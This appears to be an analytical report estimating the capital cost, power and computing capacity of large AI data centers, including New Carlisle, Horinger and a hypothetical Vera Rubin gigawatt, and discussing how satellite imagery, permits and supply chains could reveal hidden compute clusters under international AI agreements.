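Epoch AI assumes a gross margin of 55–70% for Broadcom's 2023 fiscal year. At that margin, a TPU that cost $1,000 to make would sell for between $2,200 and $3,300. Dividing Broadcom's TPU revenue by the price gives the number of chips, so if the assumed price is too low, the chip count will be too high. The estimate of total spending is more reliable than the price or the chip count. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent roughly $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips in 2025.

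Valuing a TPU by its performance relative to an Nvidia chip gives a much higher number. The v6e has 93% of the H100's peak performance, so at $25,000 per H100 it would be worth about $23,000, nearly six times Epoch AI's figure of $4,059. That value might matter to a customer deciding which chip to rent, but the capital cost of Google's site depends on what Google paid.

### Cost per gigawatt without Nvidia's margin

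Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt is the same for every kind of chip, but its own sales data show large differences between designers, from $8 per watt for Trainium2 to $36 for the H100. For 1 GW of IT power, the chips alone would cost:

- Trainium2: 1.15 million × $4,000 = $4.6 billion
- TPU v6e: 1.51 million × $4,059 = $6.1 billion
- Nvidia GB200: 491,000 GPUs for $15.7 billion, using Bernstein's estimate

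Using its own chips saves a company $10 billion to $11 billion. That is plausible because the company avoids paying Nvidia's gross profit, about $11.7 billion per gigawatt of IT power based on Bernstein's estimate, but still has to pay a partner like Broadcom. If the rest of the site, including transformers, generators and buildings, costs the same, the total falls from $38 billion to about $27 billion with Trainium2 or $28 billion with TPUs.

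It also leaves out the cost of designing the chip. If, for illustration, Amazon spent $1 billion developing Trainium2, that would add about $700 to each of 1.4 million chips, or $0.8 billion per gigawatt. The $4,000 price is rough, but even at $8,000 per chip the total would be below $32 billion.

Large buyers of Nvidia chips may save money too. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* cites an estimate that OpenAI cut the total cost of its computing clusters by about 30% just by threatening to buy TPUs. A discount like that would reduce Amazon's and Google's cost advantage.

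Pricing the chips separately lowers New Carlisle's capital cost from $39.3 billion to about $28 billion. At the standard rate, New Carlisle costs $48,000 per H100-equivalent, 50% more than the $32,000 for Colossus 2, which uses Nvidia chips. At $28 billion, it costs $34,000 per H100-equivalent. That is close to the Colossus 2 figure and makes Amazon's decision to use its own chips easier to understand.

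Amazon's own figure doesn't settle the question. DataCenterNews calls New Carlisle an $11 billion campus, which would be only $5 billion per gigawatt for the planned 2.2 GW, and the buildings alone should cost more than that. At Epoch AI's rate for facilities, the first 16 buildings would cost about $10.9 billion. That is close to Amazon's figure, but the match could easily be a coincidence, and Amazon may have set its budget before it settled the size of the campus.

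### Horinger: an estimate with few documents

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. According to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), it has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye relied mainly on satellite images because they had no American-style air permit or investor filing.

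The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because its buildings have few or no cooling towers. In the other two zones, they found four finished buildings with cooling towers and chillers packed onto the roofs. They used the cooling model to estimate a combined IT power of 286 MW for those four buildings.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also uses satellite images to judge which buildings were operating. One image shows what looks like condensed water vapor above a cooling tower. Others show colored "ghosts" around the fans, which appear because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. A local government announcement said the completion paperwork for the fourth had been filed around September 23, 2026, and Epoch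 AI expects it to open in December.

The 286 MW is what the cooling equipment could support, but Huawei may not have filled all the racks. Epoch AI multiplies the power by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area:

- 286 MW × 0.76 = 217 MW for all four buildings
- 217 MW − 46 MW for the unopened building = about 170 MW

The 76% covers the whole development zone, which may include other companies' data centers, so Huawei's AI buildings could be fuller or emptier than that. If they were full, the three working buildings would have 224 MW and about 107,000 H100-equivalents, almost 10% of Colossus 2.

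Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that chips began operating four months after they were sold. They estimated that the first building held both Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs and the others held only 910Cs, for a total of 8,000 910Bs and 105,000 910Cs. That would be about 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold, a plausible share for one of its main sites.

Power per chip provides a partial check. At 170 MW for 113,000 chips, each gets 1.5 kW. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* puts Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, at about 560 kW, or 1.46 kW per chip. Adding the usual 14% for other IT equipment would raise that to 1.66 kW, but the 560 kW already includes four racks of network switches, so the right figure is probably between 1.46 and 1.66 kW.

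Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval for Horinger of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The 7% estimate also depends on the date. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2's IT power at 1,246 MW. If its computing capacity has grown in proportion, Horinger now has about 5.5% as much, and will have about 7% again when its fourth building opens.

### More power for the same computing

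Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Cottier and Bye count each Huawei chip as 0.76 H100-equivalents, which gives a CloudMatrix 384 about 290 H100-equivalents, 1.6 times as many as a GB200 NVL72. But the CloudMatrix needs almost four times the power, so it uses about 2.5 times as much electricity per unit of computing. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) give a similar ratio of 2.6 in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*.

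The same gap appears between whole sites. Horinger needs 2.1 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needs 0.85 kW. A Huawei site with the same computing capacity as Colossus 2 had in Epoch AI's August estimate would need about 2.3 GW of IT power, compared with 946 MW for Colossus 2.

China could probably supply that much electricity, but the chips would be harder to get. The site would need nearly 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, and Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Production depends on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted next to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much of it as Huawei does in 2026.

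Newer chips may not reduce the power needed per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI expects a sixth building to open in 2028 with Ascend 950 chips, adding 135 MW and only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.6 kW each. Part of the difference could come from how Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents. It uses a chip's peak 8-bit rate, whether for integers or floating-point numbers, but large training runs mostly use floating-point numbers. A chip that reaches its peak only with integers therefore looks better in H100-equivalents than it would in training.

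### Comparing the three sites

| | New Carlisle | Omaha | Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,037 MW | 237 MW | 170 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 818,000 | 199,000 | 81,000 |
| IT power per H100-equivalent | 1.27 kW | 1.19 kW | 2.10 kW |
| Cost at $38 billion per GW | $39.3 billion | $9.0 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Cost with the chips priced separately | about $28 billion | about $7 billion | about $6.7 billion |

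The cost is the least reliable figure for New Carlisle. Amazon's chip count supports the power and computing estimates to within about 10%, but the cost estimate uses a standard rate that includes Nvidia's profit, which Amazon doesn't pay.

The least certain estimate for Omaha is its IT power, because the cooling towers could support more than twice as much. An error in that estimate would also affect the estimates of computing capacity and cost. A wrong guess about the TPU generations would not change the power estimate.

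For Horinger, the cost estimate most needs better data, even though the two totals in the table nearly agree. Epoch AI's standard method multiplies occupied power by American prices, so it leaves out the cost of the space around empty racks. The separate calculation includes that space, adding together $2.2 billion for the chips, $1.8 billion for other computing hardware and $2.7 billion for buildings with 224 MW of capacity. But it still uses American prices for everything except the chips, and it values each 910C at $20,000, a price Huawei doesn't have to pay for its own chips. Chinese construction contracts or Huawei's manufacturing costs would improve the estimate more than another satellite image would.

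## A Vera Rubin gigawatt: what the next generation of chips changes

Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt assumes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so it is probably too low for a site that opens in 2027. By then many buyers will be installing the next generation, Vera Rubin, which combines a Vera CPU with a Rubin GPU. In June 2026 Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's racks, estimated that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin would cost up to $47 billion.

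### Working through Foxconn's numbers

Liu's gigawatt has about 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, according to Mujtaba, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. A Vera Rubin rack still has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so the other figures follow:

- 3,557 × 72 = 256,000 GPUs
- 3,557 × $9.1 million = $32.4 billion for the racks
- $47 billion − $32.4 billion = $14.6 billion for the facility
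- $9.1 million ÷ 72 = $126,000 per GPU for the rack
- $47 billion ÷ 256,000 = $184,000 per GPU for the whole site
- 1 GW ÷ 256,000 = 3.9 kW per GPU

For comparison, a GPU in a bare GB200 rack cost about $43,000 in 2025.

Foxconn's estimate seems to be borrowed. On June 8 Bernstein published a report with the same rack count, rack price and power bill, according to Wallstreetcn's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨* (2026), a Chinese news summary. Two analysts working separately would be unlikely to both arrive at 3,557 racks, so the two should count as one estimate.

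Bernstein's report also explains which gigawatt this is. It gives each rack a rated power of 220 kW and assumes that the racks draw about 78% of the site's electricity:

- 1,000 MW × 0.78 ÷ 220 kW = about 3,550 racks

So the gigawatt is facility power, as in Bernstein's Blackwell budget. At the same PUE of 1.15, a full gigawatt of IT power would run about 4,090 racks with 295,000 GPUs, at 3.4 kW per GPU, and would cost about $54 billion.

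A less efficient site would hold fewer racks. With Epoch AI's usual overheads, 1.14 for other IT equipment and a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, a gigawatt of facility power is enough for 2,850 to 3,320 racks. A planned project in Japan fits the lower number. Tom's Hardware describes a 140 MW site for a consortium called Noetra, with about 27,500 Rubin GPUs in 382 racks:

- 382 × 220 kW = 84 MW
- 84 MW × 1.14 × 1.4 = 134 MW

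Bernstein's 78% would give only 108 MW. The project supports the figure of 220 kW per rack, but Bernstein's overheads may be too low for some sites, or Noetra may have arranged for more power than it needs.

### Why the rack costs twice as much

In May, Morgan Stanley estimated the price of the same rack at $7.8 million, about double its $4 million estimate for a GB300 rack, the last Blackwell version. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, the bank put the GPUs at almost $4 million, up 57%, and the memory at about $2 million, up 435%. These two items account for about four fifths of the $3.8 million increase.

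Most other parts became more expensive too. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell* (2026) reports increases of 233% for circuit boards, 182% for a common type of capacitor and 82% for the substrates that chips sit on.

Bernstein's higher estimate breaks down like this:

| Component | Cost per rack |
|---|---|
| 72 Rubin GPUs at $55,000 | $3.96 million |
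| 36 Vera CPUs at about $5,000 | $0.18 million |
| High-bandwidth memory for the GPUs | $1.09 million |
| Ordinary memory for the CPUs | $0.80 million |
| Storage drives | $1.28 million |
| Networking | $1.27 million |
| Cooling and power supplies | $0.31 million |
| Not itemized | $0.21 million |
| Total | $9.10 million |

Memory costs more partly because a Rubin rack has more of it. Each rack has 54 terabytes of CPU memory, about four times as much as its predecessor, and roughly 50% more high-bandwidth memory and storage. Prices have also risen steeply. By May 2026, the flash chips in storage drives cost around eleven times as much as they did at their low in April 2023.

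Bernstein blames Morgan Stanley's lower total on "stale memory prices", according to Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. High-bandwidth memory cost about $16.60 per gigabyte in June, and Bernstein expects $53 in 2027, when Nvidia will be shipping Rubin in volume. For the 20.7 terabytes in a rack, that is:

- 20,700 GB × $16.60 = $0.34 million
- 20,700 GB × $53 = $1.10 million

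The difference is about $0.75 million, but the two banks' estimates are $1.3 million apart. Bernstein may have counted some of the memory twice. Both banks price the GPU at $55,000, and high-bandwidth memory is part of the GPU package. Bernstein's figures for CPU memory and storage add up to $2.08 million, almost exactly Morgan Stanley's figure for memory, which Zafar thinks leaves out the memory inside the GPUs. If the $55,000 already includes that memory, Bernstein's estimate for the rack should be about $8 million.

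Later figures leave the price uncertain. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* describes a bill of materials with $4,943 of high-bandwidth memory per GPU. That is about $17 per gigabyte, far below $53, but it is a cost estimate, and Nvidia may charge its customers more.

Tom's Hardware gives quotes of $5 million to $7 million per rack in its article on the Noetra project. These quotes may leave out some of the memory. Morgan Stanley thinks the price could fall to about $6.7 million if a large cloud company buys the memory modules itself, but the company still has to pay for them. With $15 billion for the facility, the different rack prices lead to these totals:

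| Rack price | 3,557 racks | Whole site |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $17.8 billion | $33 billion |
| $7 million | $24.9 billion | $40 billion |
| $7.8 million | $27.7 billion | $43 billion |
| $9.1 million | $32.4 billion | $47 billion |

A range of $43 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt of facility power seems reasonable until buyers' invoices become public. Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in its third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. At these prices, that would pay for about 2,200 to 2,560 complete racks, or 0.6 to 0.7 of Foxconn's gigawatt. It would correspond to more racks if part of each rack's price goes to other suppliers.

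### Checking the power bill and the depreciation

Liu's annual power bill of $1.3 billion implies a price of electricity. A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 million MWh:

- $1.3 billion ÷ 8.76 million MWh = $148 per MWh, or about 15 cents per kWh

Bernstein made the same two assumptions for Blackwell, and both are on the high side. Epoch AI gives a usual range whose middle is 70% of capacity, and its Blackwell budget uses 8.34 cents per kWh. With those figures, the bill is $0.51 billion. A bill of $1.3 billion at 70% of capacity would require a price of 21 cents per kWh.

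Liu also said that hardware depreciation is six times the power bill, which would be $7.8 billion a year. Bernstein has almost the same number, $7.9 billion, and it equals the cost of the entire site divided by six years:

- $47.3 billion ÷ 6 = $7.9 billion

The figure includes the building, transformers and chillers as well as the hardware, all written off over six years, though the facility lasts much longer. The racks alone cost $5.4 billion a year, about four times the power bill. Spreading the $15 billion facility over 14 years adds $1.1 billion a year, for a total of $6.5 billion, or five times the power bill.

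The ratio depends even more on the power bill. If that bill is $0.51 billion, the same $6.5 billion is nearly 13 times as much. Liu is right that hardware costs far more than electricity, but his factor of six comes from depreciation and electricity figures that are both too high.

### Does hardware cost the same per watt?

Epoch AI budgets $26 billion for servers and networks per gigawatt of IT power, whichever chip is used. This works if price and power rise by the same proportion from one chip to the next. But from Blackwell to Rubin, the power of a rack rose by about two thirds while its price at least doubled.

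The following comparison divides the price of a bare server or rack by its rated power. It uses 132 kW for a GB200 rack and the 142 kW that Van Nieuwerburgh assumes for a GB300 rack:

| Hardware and source of the price | Price | Price per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip H100 server, SemiAnalysis, August 2025 | $190,000 | $19 |
| GB200 rack, SemiAnalysis, August 2025 | $3.1 million | $23 |
| GB300 rack, Morgan Stanley, May 2026 | $4.0 million | $28 |
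| GB300 rack, purchase orders, August 2026 | $5.0 million | $35 |
| Vera Rubin rack, Morgan Stanley, May 2026 | $7.8 million | $35 |
| Vera Rubin rack, Bernstein, June 2026 | $9.1 million | $41 |

The increase in cost per watt from the H100 to the GB200 overstates the change between those generations, because H100 servers had already become cheaper by August 2025. Epoch AI's older estimate for Colossus 1 was $7.1 billion of hardware for 278 MW of IT power, or $26 billion per gigawatt. The assumption of a constant cost per watt was therefore fairly accurate until Blackwell.

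In 2026 it failed, but the new chip is only part of the reason. The fourth row comes from the purchase orders behind Wing's published price of $5 million. At that price, a GB300 costs as much per watt as Morgan Stanley's Rubin rack. Wing also lists reports of $6 million to $6.5 million for a GB300, which would make it more expensive per watt than Rubin. By contrast, Morgan Stanley's own prices rise by about a quarter between the generations. The date of a price seems to matter at least as much as the chip generation, because expensive memory raises the cost of every rack on sale.

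For a Rubin site, the $26 billion estimate rises to about $32 billion to $37 billion per gigawatt of IT power, based on Morgan Stanley's and Bernstein's rack prices at 4,090 racks per gigawatt. Bernstein puts the facility cost for Rubin at about $15 billion per gigawatt of facility power, nearly the same as for Blackwell in November 2025, so the building estimate doesn't need a similar correction.

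### More computing for each dollar

A higher cost per watt doesn't make computing more expensive if the chips do enough extra work with each watt:

cost per unit of computing = cost per watt ÷ computing per watt

Bernstein compares a Rubin rack rated at 2,520 petaflops (1 petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) with a Blackwell rack rated at 720, and calls both figures 8-bit. The Blackwell figure assumes sparsity, since without it the rack's 72 GPUs provide 5 petaflops each, or 360 in total. The Rubin figure may be a different kind of rating, because it matches the 2.5 exaflops (2,500 petaflops) of training performance that Philpot's *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72* lists beside a 4-bit figure for inference (answering users' requests).

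Both readings of the 2,520 petaflops give an 8-bit rate of about 1,260 petaflops without sparsity. If the figure is 8-bit with sparsity, the rate without sparsity is half. If it is 4-bit without sparsity, the 8-bit rate is also about half, because chips like these usually work half as fast with numbers twice as long. Rubin therefore has 3.5 times Blackwell's performance per rack, and each Rubin GPU counts as about 8.8 H100-equivalents.

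For a gigawatt of facility power, Bernstein's June figures then give:

| | Blackwell | Vera Rubin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $40.5 billion | $47.3 billion | +17% |
| GPUs | 427,000 | 256,000 | −40% |
| H100-equivalents | 1.08 million | 2.26 million | +110% |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $37,500 | $20,900 | −44% |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 0.93 kW | 0.44 kW | −52% |

The cost per watt rises by a factor of 1.17 and the computing per watt by a factor of 2.10, so a unit of computing costs 1.17 ÷ 2.10, or 56%, of what it did before. Estimates of the Blackwell baseline vary, however. Bernstein put the same gigawatt at $35 billion in November 2025 and at $36.5 billion in October 2026. Against those figures, Rubin's total is 35% or 30% higher, but computing still costs at least a third less.

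These are peak ratings, and real workloads may gain more or less. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports early tests in which Rubin ran the language model DeepSeek R1 with 5.4 times the performance per megawatt and 5 times the performance per dollar. The tests used engineering samples and measured inference, which depends heavily on memory speed, so they don't show how fast Rubin trains a model. NVIDIA advertises that Rubin can train a model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell. That implies four times the performance per GPU, slightly more than the 3.5 times in the peak ratings.

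Colossus 2 shows how the chip generation changes an estimate. Epoch AI projected in August that the site would have 1,531 MW of IT power, 1.82 million H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $58.0 billion in early 2027. By late October, the site had reached 1,246 MW and 1.48 million H100-equivalents. If xAI filled the remaining 285 MW with Rubin racks at Bernstein's price, the hardware would raise the capital cost about $3 billion (5%) above Epoch AI's projection, but the site would have 2.2 million H100-equivalents, over 20% more than projected.

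### The largest site of 2030

Pilz and colleagues projected in 2025 that the leading cluster of 2030 would have 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW of power, or $100,000 and 4.5 kW per chip. The power per chip still looks plausible next to Rubin's 3.9 kW, but a Rubin GPU already costs $126,000 including its share of the rack. At Bernstein's rack price, the 2.3 million Rubin GPUs that 9 GW could power would cost about $290 billion, 45% more than the projection.

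Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, which is growth by a factor of 2.3 a year and faster than the yearly doubling in the older study. The trend has held so far. Extending it to late October 2026 gives about 1,300 MW, close to Colossus 2's 1,246 MW.

The three sites that Epoch AI expects to break the record in 2028 are each about half as large as the trend predicts. The largest, Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 2,263 MW in May 2028, compared with about 4,600 MW on the trend. Epoch AI also fitted a separate line to the planned sites and found slower growth, of 1.5 times a year.

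The different rates lead to very different sites by mid-2030:

| Basis | IT power | Rubin GPUs | Hardware at Bernstein's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 projection of 9 GW of facility power | 7.8 GW | 2.3 million | $290 billion |
| Trend since 2024, 2.3 times a year | 26 GW | 7.7 million | $970 billion |
| Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028, then 1.5 times a year | 5.3 GW | 1.6 million | $200 billion |

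A site with 26 GW of IT power is hard to believe, because it would need about 30 GW in total. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026), an article on an International Energy Agency report, gives a projected capacity of around 50 GW for 93 large "AI factories" combined. The site would also need about a sixth of the 174 GW that Mujtaba's article forecasts for all the world's data centers in 2030.

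A range of 5 to 10 GW of IT power is more plausible. The site would reach roughly the upper end if the record doubled every year after Fairwater Wisconsin.

Computing capacity may stay closer to its trend than power does, because better chips would make up for the shortfall in power. Epoch AI found that the record for computing at one site doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3 times a year, and it expects Meta's Hyperion to be back near that trend in January 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Hyperion's power, about 1,680 MW, is far below the trend for power. That works out to about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, nearly twice the ratio at Colossus 2 and not far below the 2,600 for a site full of Rubin GPUs.

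### What could break the forecast

The growth rate is the weakest input because it is estimated from six records in two years, and in two of those New Carlisle broke its own record. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is 1.9 to 2.7 times a year. Starting from 946 MW in June 2026, four years of growth at those rates gives 12 to 50 GW. Current construction plans don't narrow this range much, because a site that opens in mid-2030 may not break ground until 2028. The whole Abilene campus took 29 months from land clearing.

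Money could slow growth sooner. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding. However, Epoch AI concluded in its study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

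In June, analysts on average expected capital spending by the large cloud companies to grow 69% in 2026 but only about 13% in 2027. If a gigawatt costs 17% more, 13% more money buys about 3% less new capacity. The largest site could still grow quickly, but only by taking a bigger share of the total. Bernstein suspects the analysts' forecast for 2027 is too low.

Memory could limit how many racks ship as well as raise their price. Bernstein warns that a shortage of the memory used with the Vera CPU may hold back shipments, and that Nvidia might respond by selling racks with less of it and letting customers add more later. A lower rack price in 2027 might therefore reflect less memory, so an estimator would have to check how much is included.

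More spending can't quickly remove the limits of the grid. The International Energy Agency reported that power production and distribution were barely keeping up with AI data centers, according to Morales. On-site turbines got Colossus 2 past 1 GW, but at about 22 MW per turbine, as at Southaven, a site with 10 GW of IT power would need more than 500 turbines.

Companies may also spread a training cluster across several sites. Epoch AI notes that campuses connected by a network could act as one cluster, though this is uncommon so far and nobody has demonstrated it at the largest scale. If it became normal, the size of the largest single site could level off while training clusters kept growing, and a forecast based on single sites would miss that growth.

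## A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips: why concealment is hard

Nearly all the sites so far had owners who published something about them, if only to attract investors or get a permit. A government that signed an international agreement limiting AI would have the harder task of finding out whether another country had a large undeclared cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden chips is the part of such an agreement most likely to fail, and that smaller clusters are harder to find.

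A useful test case is a secret site with 100,000 H100s, as many as xAI first ran in Memphis. The servers would have a combined rating of about 130 MW, and with efficient cooling the whole site would draw up to about 160 MW. Most of the traces depend on power rather than computing capacity, so newer chips would make them smaller:

| Chips that provide 100,000 H100-equivalents | Number | Facility power |
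|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 160 MW |
| Blackwell | 39,500 | 93 MW |
| Vera Rubin | 11,400 | 44 MW |

Some real sites are about this size. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* lists a campus in Virginia with 88,000 H100-equivalents, 82 MW of IT power and a capital cost of $3.1 billion. In a satellite image, analysts saw colored artifacts around the cooling tower fans, like those at Horinger, and concluded that one of the buildings was running.

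### What 100,000 chips leave behind

Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s need at least 4,000 square meters of floor space, plus over 1,000 for cooling. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need at least 25,000 square meters. If all the heat from 139 MW of IT equipment escaped through an area that size, it would average more than 5,000 watts per square meter, over five times the strength of full sunlight.

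Figures from other sites give a rough idea of the rest:

| Trace | Amount for 100,000 H100s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chillers | 80 to 95 | 1.7 MW each, as at Colossus 2 |
| Cooling towers, as an alternative | 5 or 6 | 30 MW each, as at Google's Omaha site |
| Substation capacity | about 150 MW | the first phase of Colossus 1 |
| Racks | about 1,560 | 64 chips per rack |
| Hands-on repairs | about 17 a day | one a year for every 16 chips |
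| Capital cost | $5.3 billion | 139 MW at $38 billion per GW |

A site with full backup power would also have more than 50 diesel generators of 3 MW each, though a training site may have far fewer, as Fairwater does.

Construction exposes the project to many people. At Abilene, Crusoe had about 2,000 workers on site each day when only the first two buildings, with room for 100,000 GPUs, were well advanced. The Office of Governor Tate Reeves says Amazon's data centers in Mississippi have created thousands of indirect jobs in construction, the supply chain and related services.

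If each of n people has the same small chance p of revealing the project, and they decide independently, then:

chance that at least one talks = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2,000 people work on a hidden cluster and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 86%. If each person's chance is 1 in 10,000, it falls to 18%. These individual probabilities are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they don't in practice. An electrician may not know what a building is for, and a state can frighten a whole workforce into silence.

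Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) nevertheless give people a central role in the verification plan they propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three of its six main layers are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and public information only as supplements. They also warn that nobody knows how well the human layers would work, since that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

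Suppliers and lenders know about a project too. Waits for transformers are long, so a manufacturer may have the order on its books for more than a year. Details can reach the public through a supplier or a law firm, as with xAI's turbines and the financing at Abilene. A government paying from a secret budget could avoid the lenders, but it would still need chips, transformers and chillers.

Permits are another source of evidence in places where governments publish them. Business Insider collected diesel generator permits from every American state and matched the applicants to their parent companies, which produced a list of 1,240 data center sites. A blog post, *American Data Centers* (2025), analyzes that list. Even permits that attract little notice stay on file. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* identified at least 38 Texas data centers that had received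 minor permits for on-site power since 2024, covering more than 2,100 backup generators. A national government building its own secret site could skip this paperwork, so permits are much more useful for finding a company's cluster than a government's.

### How Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings in Mississippi

One of the best-documented searches for a data center took place in Madison County, Mississippi, although Amazon's project there wasn't a secret. In January 2024, Governor Tate Reeves announced that a technology company would build data centers at two sites north of Jackson. Insurance Journal's *Mississippi Lawmakers Approve Incentives for 2 Large Amazon Data Centers* (2024) reports that he withheld the company's name until legislators had approved $44 million in incentives. Amazon then announced a $10 billion investment in two complexes. In May, Reeves took part in a groundbreaking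 ceremony, which his office publicized in *Amazon Web Services Breaks Ground on Largest Economic Development Project* (2024).

What Epoch AI lacked was the exact location. A New York Times report had alerted its analysts to Amazon's Mississippi data centers, and they knew the county. They then worked from the large scale to the small:

1. They looked at images of a large part of the county and noticed a big area of freshly cleared land.
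2. They zoomed in and found buildings that could be data centers.
3. They compared these buildings with Amazon's campus in Indiana and recognized the same design.

The comparison mattered because Amazon's standard buildings have no visible coolers, so an analyst who had never seen such a building could easily have mistaken it for a warehouse.

Both of Amazon's sites in the county are larger than the hypothetical cluster. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* estimates that one has 284 MW of IT power and 214,000 H100-equivalents, and its *Amazon Ridgeland* estimates 228 MW and 171,000 H100-equivalents for the other. At Ridgeland, analysts counted four buildings as operational because the shells, backup generators and most of the landscaping looked complete. They excluded a fifth, which had a roof but no cooling equipment yet.

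The search was quick because the analysts knew the county, the owner and what the owner's buildings look like. Somebody looking for an undeclared site might know none of these. Another of Epoch AI's finds is a little closer to that situation. While its analysts were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the images led them to Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't been looking for. Nothing suggests that either company was hiding its sites.

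Earthworks can also be visible before the owner announces anything. The Federation of American Scientists examined images of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 3, 2024 shows two fenced construction yards, more than five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. But only the yards and some storage units were visible, which was not enough to tell that a data center was coming.

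### What optical and thermal images show

How much an analyst can learn from an image depends mainly on its resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers:

| Type of image | Resolution | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|
| Optical, free (Sentinel-2) | 10 m | cleared land, new roads, large roofs |
| Optical, commercial | 50 cm | data halls, substations, rows of generators |
| Optical, sharpest commercial | 30 cm or less | the fans on each cooling unit |
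| Thermal, commercial | 3.5 m | which coolers and substations are warm |

At 10 meters per pixel, the hypothetical site would cover at least 250 pixels, enough to notice that something large has appeared but not to identify it. Anyone can run this kind of check with a script from a webinar by the Center for Progressive Reform, CPR (2026). The script downloads Sentinel-2 images of a 6 km square taken a year apart, choosing from a 30-day window to minimize cloud. One example compares an Amazon site in November 2024 and November 2025.

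Epoch AI identifies a data center by its combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. A warehouse can be as large, but it is surrounded mostly by loading bays and trucks. The signs vary between countries. In China and the Gulf states, for instance, the substation may be inside a building. Analysts can also see details during construction that the roof later covers. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images of the foundations could reveal how many rows of racks a hall will hold.

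The same study concludes that optical images are better for following the construction of a known site than for finding an unknown one. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, so a single set covering all 9.8 million square kilometers of the United States would cost nearly $150 million. A government with its own satellites doesn't have to buy images, but it still has to decide which of millions of buildings to examine more closely.

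A thermal satellite records infrared radiation, which grows stronger as a surface gets warmer. Its images can show whether a finished site is operating, which is hard to tell from an optical image. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) describes images in which individual chillers and substations under load stand out from idle ones, and the company says it can often detect a site starting up days or weeks before the owner announces it. This is sales material and gives no error rates. Its example is an image of a large bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu (2025) had released the month before, so it demonstrates monitoring a known site rather than discovering a new one.

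Rockdale also shows a limit of thermal images, because a hall of bitcoin-mining machines gives off heat just as a hall of GPUs does. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest draw up to 500 MW. A searcher who found an unexplained 150 MW heat source would still need other evidence that it contained AI chips.

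Aircraft and drones can get closer. xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, but photographs from a flight in early 2025 showed 35. Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'* includes thermal drone footage of DataOne, an AI data center in Vineland, New Jersey. At least 45 of its 62 generators were running, and none had a permit. A thermal camera could count those generators, which a search of permit files would have missed. But a foreign government can refuse access to its airspace.

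### Detectability by size

The most specific estimate of how small a site can be before satellites miss it comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who put the drop in detectability near 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW. Their reasoning starts with the cooling equipment:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How common it is on American commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
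| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m², 43% of larger ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | central chillers on 3% of buildings |
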